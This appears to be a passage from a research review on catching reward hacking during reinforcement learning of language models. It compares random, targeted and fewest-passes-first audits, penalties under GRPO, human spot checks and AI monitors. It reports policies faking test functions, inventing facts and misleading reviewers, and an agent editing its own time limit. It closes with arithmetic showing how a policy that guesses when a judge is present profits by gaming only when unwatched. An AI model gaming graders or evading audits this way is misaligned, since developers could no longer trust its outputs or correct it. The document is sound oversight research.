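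Another explanation is that the incentive against extra rent varied with the audit rate, even though the expected fine was the same. Suppose an answer's rent is already above the tolerance and rises by one unit while its quality stays the same. If the audit probability is p, the answer's expected fine rises by 1, but its reward before the fine rises by only 1 − p on average, because the extra unit counts only when nobody audits the answer. Its average reward therefore falls by p, which is 0.02 at the lowest audit rate and 0.2 at the highest. Extra rent was unprofitable at all three rates, but the incentive against it was ten times stronger with 20% audits than with 2%.

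Without a fine, replacing the scores of 5% of answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points. Adding the fine brought the gain to 4.3 points, so most of the gain at that audit rate seems to come from the fine. The 20% rate, at which audits replaced four times as many scores, was not tested without a fine, so it is uncertain how much of the overall trend is due to audit frequency itself.

### A predictable rule for choosing audits

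In the same study's targeted audits, the developer audited an answer whenever the ordinary reward model's score exceeded that of a reward model from another family by more than a fixed amount. This rule would have selected 5% of answers before reinforcement learning, but the two models' scores diverged further as the policy changed, and the share selected rose to 8.2%.

Targeted audits at a rate of 8.2% produced a win rate 2.3 points higher than random audits at 5%, but the interval runs from −1.0 to 5.3, so the data are consistent with a moderate advantage for targeting and with none. The researchers concluded that random audits were as efficient as targeted ones, because the win rate rose by about 0.28 points per thousand audits under random selection at 5% and 0.26 under targeting. That comparison favours random selection, because the targeted condition used more audits and additional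 random audits had sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the random rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a point, leaving the win rate below that of targeting at 8.2%.

A policy might learn to give answers that keep the disagreement between the two reward models just below the fixed audit threshold. Economists look for a similar pattern in tax data, called bunching, in which unusually many people report incomes just under the point where a higher rate or a stricter check begins. To test for bunching, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the disagreement scores outside a narrow band below the threshold, then compared the number of answers inside the band with the number the curve predicted.

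Under targeted audits, the band contained 3.7% more answers than predicted (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 points, but its interval (−0.2 to 7.6) includes zero. The audit rate also rose during training, so the policy was not avoiding audits on a large scale. The excess under targeted audits is at most a weak sign that the policy was learning the rule.

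### Two reward models instead of an audit

The condition with two small reward models used no audits and rewarded each answer with the lower of the two scores. Its win rate was 61.4%, below the 66.6% for a single reward model. This is limited evidence against ensembles, because there were only two runs and their win rates differed noticeably. The larger reward models, which were not used in this condition's training, also scored its answers slightly higher than those of the single-model policy (1.78 against 1.67 standard deviations). The ensemble's answers averaged 728 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 424, and the judges may have marked them down for their length, though the study did not test this.

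Neither reward model could check facts. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama reward model left at least 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Taking the lower of the two scores may discourage habits that only one model rewards, but it still leaves facts unchecked.

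### Auditing programs that pass a weak test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied a case where each output either is a hack or is not. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for LeetCode problems in the environment that Wong and colleagues used, where a program can replace the tests with its own test function. An audit runs the real tests on the program.

The researchers trained the policy without audits until 24% of its outputs were hacks, then continued for 40 steps under different audit rules. At each step, the policy wrote 16 programs for each of 16 problems. A passing program earned 3.5, a program that compiled but failed earned 0.5, and a hack caught by an audit earned −2.5. Each rule allowed audits of about a third of the passing programs.

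| Which passing programs were audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single programs at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passing programs first (a group is the set of 16 programs for one problem) removed almost all hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many audits as random selection over the whole run, because the audit budget was a fraction of the number of passing programs, and fewer programs passed once the hacks had disappeared.

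The hacking rate understates the difference, because a program can include a fake test function and still be correct. In the last ten steps, 84–95% of programs under random group audits defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% under the fewest-first rule. On problems not used in training, 49–62% of programs were hacks after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after fewest-first audits. The share of correct programs was about the same after both, so removing the hacks did not make the policy noticeably better at programming.

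The researchers repeated the comparison once in Countdown-Code, the number-puzzle testbed described earlier, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and auditing 28% of passing answers. Training ended with 50% hacks under random group audits and 0.1% under the fewest-first rule. Here the model trained under the fewest-first rule also had a solve rate on new puzzles that was 5.3 percentage points higher.

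The rewards explain why random audits of LeetCode programs were too weak. Adding a fake test function to a correct program does not lower its reward, because an audit finds nothing wrong. If the program is wrong, the fake tests raise its reward from 0.5 to 3.5 when nobody audits it and lower it to −2.5 when somebody does. The possible gain and loss are both 3, so fake tests raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an audit is below 50%, on easy and hard problems alike. This assumes that adding them does not make the program itself worse. The audit rate was only 33%. After training with random group audits, policies included their own tests in 94% of programs for the hardest third of a set of new problems and in 99% for the easiest third, as the calculation would suggest.

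But the fewest-first rule succeeded with the same budget and penalty. It succeeded because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

### Why a hack gains most when its siblings fail

In GRPO, an output's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, usually after division by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes similar outputs more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger number has a stronger effect. If k of the K outputs in a group pass and the rest all earn the same failure reward, each passing output has an advantage of

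√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

The next table shows what this means for a group of 16 in which every passing output is a hack.

| Hacks that pass | Advantage of each | Total for all hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If one output in a group of 16 is a hack and the other 15 are failures, the hack scores far above the average, so the update strongly reinforces it. If 15 of the 16 are hacks, each scores close to the average and is reinforced only slightly. A group with 4 hacks and a group with 12 push the policy towards hacking by the same total amount, 6.7, but the developer needs only 4 audits to reverse the push from the first group, compared with 12 for the second.

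Groups with few passes also tend to come from hard problems, where a passing output is more likely to be a hack. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55–63% of fewest-first audits found a hack, compared with 44–46% of random group audits.

Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first minimises the total push towards hacking, among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof also assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in a group with few. The researchers could measure the total push on about 1,000 prompts before a run began, and they predicted that training would suppress hacking only if the total was negative. These predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance.

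The size of the push was less informative than its sign. The researchers designed a rule that audited only part of each group and made the measured push more negative, but in training it left more hacking than the fewest-first rule (48% against 31%). Even the fewest-first rule did badly in this comparison, where the runs started from step 120 of the unaudited training and audited a fifth of passing programs. With the same budget, two runs from step 80 had brought hacking below 0.3%. The step 120 result for the fewest-first rule comes from a single run, but it fits the earlier argument that audits should begin before hacking spreads.

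### Why a caught hack must score below a failure

A caught hack would have failed without the trick, so the obvious response is to give it the reward for failure. In a group of 4 hacks and 12 failures, where a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 if all 4 hacks pass. Each hack's reward is then 0.75 above the average and each failure's is 0.25 below it, before dividing by the standard deviation.

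If an audit catches all four hacks and resets their rewards to 0, all 16 outputs have the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Hacks in unaudited groups still have positive advantages, so the policy continues to learn to hack. If the caught hacks instead earn −1, the average reward falls to −0.25. Each hack is then 0.75 below the average and each failure 0.25 above it, which exactly reverses their original advantages.

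The reward that produces this reversal is 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. With the LeetCode rewards, that is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. Li and colleagues tested how much this reward matters by auditing, at every step, the eight groups with the fewest passes. When caught hacks earned the failure reward, 46% of outputs in the last ten steps were hacks, no better than the 42% when the researchers audited eight random groups. The share was 0.04% when caught hacks earned −2.5.

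Auditing every passing program did not fully make up for a weak penalty. In three runs in which caught hacks earned the failure reward, between 1% and 21% of outputs were still hacks at the end, and between 2% and 43% contained fake tests. The insurance calculation may explain why the results varied so much. When every passing program is audited and caught hacks earn the failure reward, fake tests neither raise nor lower the average reward, so training does not consistently discourage them. Hacking disappeared in all three runs in which caught hacks earned a reward of −2.5.

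This may also help to explain why Wong and colleagues found, as described in the previous section, that light penalties did little to stop hacking in the same LeetCode environment. They tried penalties of half, one and two times the 3-point reward for passing the tests. A hack that earns 3.5 points and loses 3 ends up with 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure. Only the heaviest penalty makes a hack score lower than an ordinary failure, at −2.5.

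### Why a larger fine stops helping

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a larger fine, because the fine also raises the standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that no output's advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 in a group of 16. (The figure of −3.9 in the theory section uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) As the fine on one output grows, that output's advantage approaches this limit, and the advantage of every other output in the group, including any hack that escaped the audit, approaches +0.25.

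One of the paper's examples uses a group of eight responses from Countdown-Code, four of them hacks and four failures. A pass earns a reward of 1.2 and a failure 0.2. An audit catches one hack and lowers its reward to −5.94. After division by the group's standard deviation, the caught hack has an advantage of −2.42, the other three hacks +0.59 and the failures +0.17. Even with the heavy penalty, training therefore reinforces the undetected hacks more strongly than the honest failures.

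The fine was this large because the researchers scaled it up to compensate for auditing only 28% of passing answers, chosen at random. Without the division, the average push on hacks would be the same as if the developer had audited everything. This method reduced hacking to below 1% in all three training runs without the division. In one run with the division, 19% of outputs were still hacks at the end.

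The limit is even stricter when audits cover whole groups. If a group contains only hacks and failures and an audit catches all the hacks, every fine large enough to put hacks below failures gives the same advantages after the division. The audit reverses the group's push towards hacking but doesn't make it stronger, so if the developer selects such groups at random, the average push turns against hacking only when the audit rate exceeds 50%. In LeetCode runs that audited 40% of groups at random and gave caught hacks a reward of −11.5, the fine did not suppress hacking in either of two attempts. Auditing 40% of individual programs with the same fine worked better, but hacking still reached 14% in one of the two runs.

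The fewest-first rule also failed when the audit budget was very small. When it audited 10% of passing programs, hacks made up 40% of outputs at the end of one run and 45% at the end of another. Lowering the reward for caught hacks to −11.5 helped only briefly. Hacking fell to 2% around the middle of the run, rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten more steps.

A 10% budget did work when the researchers strengthened the effect of audits after the division. They calculated how much each audit changed the advantages in its group and multiplied that change by 3.1, which reduced hacking to 0.04% in the single run they tried. A developer using this kind of GRPO would therefore do better to apply a heavier penalty to the advantages than to the raw rewards.

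Strengthening rare audits makes training noisier, which can hurt performance. In Countdown-Code, the heavily scaled random fines suppressed hacking but left the policy solving 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than the fewest-first rule. *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026) had proposed a correction that scales the advantages of randomly audited groups so that their average matches a full audit. When the researchers tested this correction, they saw a similar loss. An actual full audit avoided the loss and came within about two points of the fewest-first rule, which used only 28% as many audits. The loss therefore comes from the randomness of the corrections or from how they distribute the audits, not from matching a full audit on average.

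### A correction applied outside the reward

Moya and colleagues avoided the limits on fines by leaving the reward unchanged. As the theory section described, they used audits to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors less likely, and applied that change separately.

The test task was simple enough to check exactly. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule in the prompt, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier. After preliminary training on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, the model answered correctly 30.5% of the time and hacked 39.1%.

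The researchers then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers in each round. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers and applied their correction, 95.2% were correct and 4.4% were hacks. Auditing half gave 93.9% correct and auditing all gave 97.2%, but these differences are small compared with the variation among the five runs at each audit rate. The runs that audited a quarter of accepted answers used only 72 audits on average.

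A small number of audits was probably enough because, at each step, the researchers made the correction at least as large as the change GRPO had just made to the model. A lower audit rate therefore made the direction of the correction less accurate but did not make the correction smaller. The correction also acted on groups in which every answer passed, where GRPO by itself has no effect.

The projection step, which keeps the correction from changing how fast acceptance grows, made learning faster but did not improve the final result. With full audits, 85% of answers were correct after five rounds with the projection, compared with 66% without it. When only a quarter of accepted answers were audited, training without the projection finished slightly ahead, with 96.1% of answers correct.

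The method did not transfer easily to Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues adapted it, hacking rose to 65% with the projection and ended at 15% without it. They ran each version once. They had also changed the projection substantially, because the original rule made the policy collapse after one step when they trained all of its parameters, and the original guarantees no longer applied. They also point out that the ordinary reward continues to reinforce hacks while the correction works against it. The digit task may have been an easy case, since it had one obvious hack and the model had already practised the correct solution.

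### Why the results on random audits differ

The experiments used different tasks, penalties and training methods, as the table shows.

| | Chat answers | LeetCode | Countdown-Code | Digit task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 3 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Hacks when audits began | Reinforcement learning had not begun | 24% | 25% | 39% |
| Random audit rate | 2–20% of all answers | 33% of passing answers | 28% of passing answers | 25–100% of accepted answers |
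| Consequence of a failed audit | Auditor's score, minus 5–50 per unit of excess rent | Reward of −2.5 | Reward of −0.8 or −5.94 | Separate correction |
| Rewards divided by standard deviation | No | Yes | With −0.8; with and without for −5.94 | Yes, but not the correction |
| Result of random audits | Win rate up 1 to 5 points | 36–56% hacks | 50% hacks with −0.8; below 1% with −5.94 and no division | 2–5% hacks (lowest rate: 4%) |

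The disagreement comes partly from different standards of success. In the chat experiment, random audits at a 5% rate produced about half the improvement of having the auditor score everything, which the researchers considered a good result for so few audits. A similar effect in LeetCode would have counted as a failure, because many hacks would have remained.

The starting level of hacking cannot be the main explanation. The digit task began with the most hacks, and random audits worked well there.

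Penalties probably matter more. Under the deterrence condition, a reward of −2.5 in LeetCode or −0.8 in Countdown-Code makes a hack worse than an honest failure only if the audit rate is above 50%. Both experiments' random audit rates were far lower. With a reward of −5.94 in Countdown-Code, the threshold is 14%, well below the actual rate of 28%. The chat experiment's fines also made excess rent unprofitable, but only barely.

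The Countdown-Code runs come closest to a direct test of this explanation. Random audits failed with the mild penalty, worked with the heavy penalty without division by the standard deviation, and worked only partly with the heavy penalty when the division was restored. Random audits can probably suppress hacking if the penalty is large enough for the audit rate and the division does not remove its effect. This is still a conjecture, because the run with the mild penalty audited whole groups while the runs with the heavy penalty audited single answers, and no experiment varied all of these choices separately in one task.

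"Targeted" also meant different things in different experiments. In the chat experiment, an answer's own scores determined whether it was audited, so the policy could in principle learn to stay below the threshold. In Li and colleagues' experiments, selection depended on how many answers in the group passed. No single answer controls that number, but a policy that hacks consistently can make most of its group pass and so move the whole group to the end of the audit queue.

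In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks earned only the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than random groups. The heavier penalty removed hacking before this shift could happen. GRPO also reinforces hacks only weakly when most of the group passes, which reduces the incentive to hide them there.

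A developer could reduce the remaining risk by giving every group some chance of an audit, much as Zhang and colleagues proposed for audits of models' explanations. Li and colleagues tried a similar approach in one Countdown-Code run, where they gave groups with few passes a higher audit probability, but never below 10% for any group. Hacking ended at 0.3%, and the policy solved about as many new puzzles as under the strict fewest-first rule. They did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit the strict rule over a longer run.

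### Auditors that were assumed to be reliable

All the policies in these experiments were small, and most of the runs were short. The LeetCode and Countdown-Code runs lasted 40 steps, too few to show whether hacking would return later, as it did after the heavy fine with a 10% budget. All the auditors were automated. In LeetCode, Countdown-Code and the digit task, they were programs that applied the full tests or checked the exact answer. In the chat experiment, they were reward models, which agreed with the outside judges on about 86% of a set of test pairs.

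Li and colleagues assume that the auditor is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. They warn that training would push the policy towards any blind spot the auditor had. The fewest-first rule could be especially sensitive to mistakes, because it sends the auditor the outputs on which GRPO acts most strongly. Suppose only one of 16 programs passes, and it is a hack. If the audit catches it, its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75. If the auditor misses more than half of such hacks, their average advantage is still positive, so training continues to reinforce them.

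False accusations are just as harmful. The only passing program in a group may be the policy's first correct solution to a hard problem, and if the auditor wrongly condemns it, the policy receives an equally strong penalty instead of the strongest possible encouragement. If the auditor makes this mistake 20% of the time, the average advantage of such solutions falls by 40%, from 3.75 to 2.25.

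## Human spot checks: sampling and reviewer accuracy

A person can notice an exploit that nobody has described and that automatic graders and auditors were never set up to look for. A test suite compares outputs with expected values, and an AI judge follows its instructions. In one case, researchers read outputs that a large AI judge had approved and discovered that the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and then praise its own refusals.

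Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a similar case involving The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh also studied a biology lab that tests coding agents. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. (A later section covers what human readers found in transcripts of the Hugging Face incident.)

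Developers can use human checks to estimate how common gaming is, or to deter and correct it during training. Estimating how common it is takes far fewer reviews.

### How many outputs to review

If a share r of outputs is gamed and a reviewer spots a gamed output with probability d, then n random reviews find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when 1% of outputs are gamed.

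| Gamed outputs the reviewer spots | Chance that 300 reviews find one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| A quarter | 53% | 1,197 |

The total number of outputs hardly matters. Three hundred reviews are about as informative for ten million outputs as for ten thousand.

If reviewers who make no mistakes check 300 random outputs and find no gaming, the developer can be 95% confident that the gaming rate is below about 1%. If the reviewers spot only half of gamed outputs, that upper limit rises to about 2%, and if nobody knows what share they spot, the developer can't set an upper limit. A sample of this size also gives only a rough estimate of the gaming rate. If reviewers who make no mistakes find three gamed outputs in 300, the result is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%.

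Wrongly flagging honest outputs makes the estimate much worse. Suppose 1% of outputs are gamed, and reviewers spot half of those but also flag 5% of honest ones. Out of 300 outputs, they flag about 16, of which only one or two are gamed. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, three times the true rate. Reducing that error to a quarter of a point would take about 41,000 reviews. Having an expert re-examine the 16 flagged outputs takes far less work, but it doesn't find the gamed outputs that the first reviewers missed.

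The calculation also assumes that the developer draws outputs one at a time. GRPO produces outputs in groups, and reviewing whole groups can miss gaming that is concentrated in a few prompts. If the policy games every answer to 1% of prompts and none of the others, reviewing all 16 answers to each of 19 prompts takes 304 reviews but has only a 17% chance of finding any gaming.

Deterrence depends on the share of outputs reviewed, so a sample large enough for an estimate can be far too small to deter gaming. If a training run produces a million outputs, 300 reviews cover only 0.03% of them. In the earlier example where gaming earns 1 and honest work 0.6, reviewers who spot half of the gamed outputs they review could deter gaming only with a fine of nearly 2,700, and dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation would cancel most of the fine's effect. At such low rates, human review is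 useful mainly for finding exploits. The developer can then fix the grader or write an automatic check for the exploit and run it on every output.

### Random outputs or the highest-scored ones

Reviewing the highest-scored outputs can find gaming much faster. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are gamed, and that all the gamed outputs score in the top tenth. One in ten of the top outputs is then gamed, so 29 perfect reviews have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Training also strongly reinforces these outputs, so correcting them has a larger effect.

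Checking only the top-scoring tenth of outputs has no advantage over random sampling if gamed outputs are spread evenly across the scores, and it finds none if they all score just below that tenth. With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, every accepted output ties for the highest score. High-scoring outputs may also be harder to judge, because training has favoured whatever looks good to the grader. If all the gamed outputs are in the top tenth, reviewers who detect them at half the usual rate would still find five times as many as under random sampling.

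A sample of only the top-scoring outputs cannot show how common gaming is overall, so a developer with 300 reviews could use 200 for random outputs and 100 for outputs that score in the top tenth. If 1% of all outputs are gamed and half of those score in the top tenth, reviewers who make no mistakes have an 87% chance of finding at least one gamed output in the random sample and a 99% chance in the top-tenth sample. The random sample gives a simple estimate of the overall rate and also covers outputs that a policy has learned to keep out of the top tenth.

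The difference between visible and hidden scores may be a better guide to gaming than the visible score alone. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on public test data but didn't work on held-out data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up their past values instead of predicting new ones. When the score was accuracy, the median drop from public to held-out data was 25 percentage points for runs that AI judges labelled as hacks and half a point for other runs. But the judges could see the held-out scores, so this difference does not independently confirm their labels.

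### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The best-known study of how training affects reviewers' ability to spot gamed outputs is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

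Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, did not tell the reviewers whether an output came from before or after training, and paid them more for correct judgements. The table shows how often reviewers accepted a wrong output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

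| Task | Reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, whereas those from before training usually failed the first one.

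A spot-check sample that is large enough at the start of training can later be too small. The programming reviewers spotted 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. If 1% of programs are wrong, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of spotting one rises from about 425 to about 575.

A pilot study also suggests that human reviewers may add less independent information than developers would hope. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with the result of the two simplest official tests, and 0.49 with the result of the full test suite. A reviewer who writes only a few simple tests largely repeats the check that a weak visible test suite has already made.

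Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the right answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so the policy could learn to sound right but had no way to learn to be right.

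They reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer model, prompts that asked for reasoning, and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result.

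The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention this. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of problem descriptions were cut off and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

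The increases for the question task are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is somewhat stronger because most of the programming problems were complete, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain in a corrected set-up. Reviewers already accepted 30–47% of the wrong outputs before training, and those figures depend less on the flaws in the set-up.

Wen and colleagues used human reviewers only after training, and the three audit studies in the previous section used automatic auditors. None of these experiments measures how the rate of human audits during training affects what a policy learns, so a developer can only extrapolate from automatic audits.

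### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent can take dozens of steps on websites and in files, and its final answer may not show where it went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review this work. In each, twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed a web-browsing agent's record of its actions. The agent's errors were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to game a grader.

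In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of those, the agent had guessed the youth ticket price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

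The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

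The third study combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the agent's ordinary record. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. When participants missed an error, their average confidence in their verdict was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new interface.

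The samples were small, but the results suggest that it is realistic to assume, as earlier, that reviewers spot half of gamed outputs. The true share may even be lower, because the agent in these tests had not learned to hide its errors. Each review took almost four minutes on average, even though the participants knew that checking was their only job.

Professional developers often do not review work in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews showing that seventeen developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead, and an observation of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which also interviewed seventeen developers, cautions that twelve of them worked at one company and that they mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review. Experienced developers often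 assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), in which case their review adds almost nothing to the test suite.

### Where people and AI judges disagree

*BAITBENCH* also compares AI judges with people. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. A third judge from another developer agreed with each of them about as often. But judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so Prasad and colleagues collected 31 labels from people who could not see the judges' verdicts.

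The cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult. After excluding those that a person or a judge had called unclear, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of them. The two judges agreed in 23 of the 25, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those 23 (78%). With so few cases, the true rate for similar cases could be from about 58% to 90%. This rate is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary runs, which are easier.

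If the human labels are right, the five mismatches are errors that both judges made, and a review of disputed runs alone would miss them. But the human reviewers may have been wrong instead, and no third check settled these cases.

The benchmark also shows that a reviewer may need the whole record of a run, because one who reads only the submitted program could miss some gaming completely. In one task the labels were random, so an agent could beat chance only by fitting its answers to the public test. In all 41 runs of that task that both judges called hacks, the judges relied on the agent's steps because the exploit was not directly visible in the final code. The passages they cited covered about half of the steps in a typical run.

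### Cost, delay and fatigue

One of Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs had 40 steps of 256 programs each. Wen and colleagues' reviewers took nine minutes per program and were paid at most $9 per judgement. At that speed and top rate, having people review a tenth of the run's programs would take about 160 hours and cost about $9,200.

The reviews would also arrive late, because one person would need about four hours to review a tenth of the programs from a single step. If training pauses for each review, 40 steps take weeks, and if it continues, it may reinforce a hack several times before anyone reports it. Delay matters much less for estimating how common gaming is, because the developer can store a random sample and review it later.

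Reviewers also find it harder to stay attentive when gaming is rare. About half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, but if 1% of programs are gamed, a reviewer who spends nine minutes on each will see a gamed one about once every fifteen hours. Passi and Singh warn that people can become complacent with an agent that usually works correctly, which makes its failures harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that relying on automation erodes the skills reviewers need, and that poor oversight could reinforce itself if human approvals become training data.

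Developers can rotate reviewers and limit their hours. They can also mix known hacks into the review queue, which gives reviewers more to find and measures how many they spot. The measurement may be too optimistic, however, because developers can plant only hacks that somebody already knows about.

### Reviewing with help from an AI

AI assistance could make human review much less costly by showing reviewers where to look. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are gamed, and an AI judge flags 80 of these along with 5% of the honest outputs. About 14% of the 575 flagged outputs are then gamed. A person who reviews 300 of the flagged outputs will see about 42 gamed ones, compared with about 3 in a random sample of 300 from all the outputs.

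The reviewer never sees the other 20 gamed outputs, so careful reviewing can't catch them. If training shifts the policy towards exploits of this kind, the reviewer will see fewer gamed outputs, which would look like success. People therefore still need to review some random outputs.

Current AI monitors also miss many decisions that a person would want to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors on records of real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking. Scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Organising the record into linked pieces of evidence improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52. The main results do not measure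 whether the monitors helped people judge the agents' work more accurately.

An aid can also pass on the agent's mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when it had not been. The researchers suggest these ticks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence. They prepared the annotations by hand, so the study tested the idea of such an aid but not how accurately an AI could produce one.

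Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own opinion. A reviewer could therefore record a verdict before reading the AI's comments. It would also help if the AI pointed to evidence the reviewer can check, such as a line of code or a browser screenshot, instead of just giving a verdict. Neither measure helps with a passage that the AI doesn't point out and the reviewer doesn't read. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on AI-assisted review had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training against a reviewer is most likely to produce.

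## Experiments on whether models can work out how they are graded

The case for layered grading assumes that a policy cannot cheaply work out which checks it faces and where they fail. To do this and profit from it, a model would need four abilities, which researchers have mostly studied separately:

- suspecting that something is grading its work
- guessing what kind of check applies, such as hidden tests or an AI judge
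- telling episodes that face an audit from those that don't
- acting on what it has inferred.

Suspecting that it is being graded helps a model little during training, because every training episode is graded and the model could simply always assume so. The suspicion matters more after training, when a model that recognises graded episodes could behave well only in those. But guessing what the grader checks can increase a model's reward during training, even if the guesses are often wrong.

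Suppose that a hack earns 1 unless an AI judge reads it, in which case it earns 0, and that an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. The judge reads half of all outputs, so a policy that always hacks earns 0.5 and honesty pays better. Now suppose that the policy guesses whether the judge will read its output, hacks when it expects no judge, and otherwise works honestly. If it guesses correctly with probability a, whether or not the judge is present, it earns

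0.3 + 0.5a,

which is more than 0.6 once a exceeds 60%. With guesses that are right 80% of the time, the policy earns 0.7. What matters is how accurate a model's guesses are, but researchers have more often measured how frequently models make them.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

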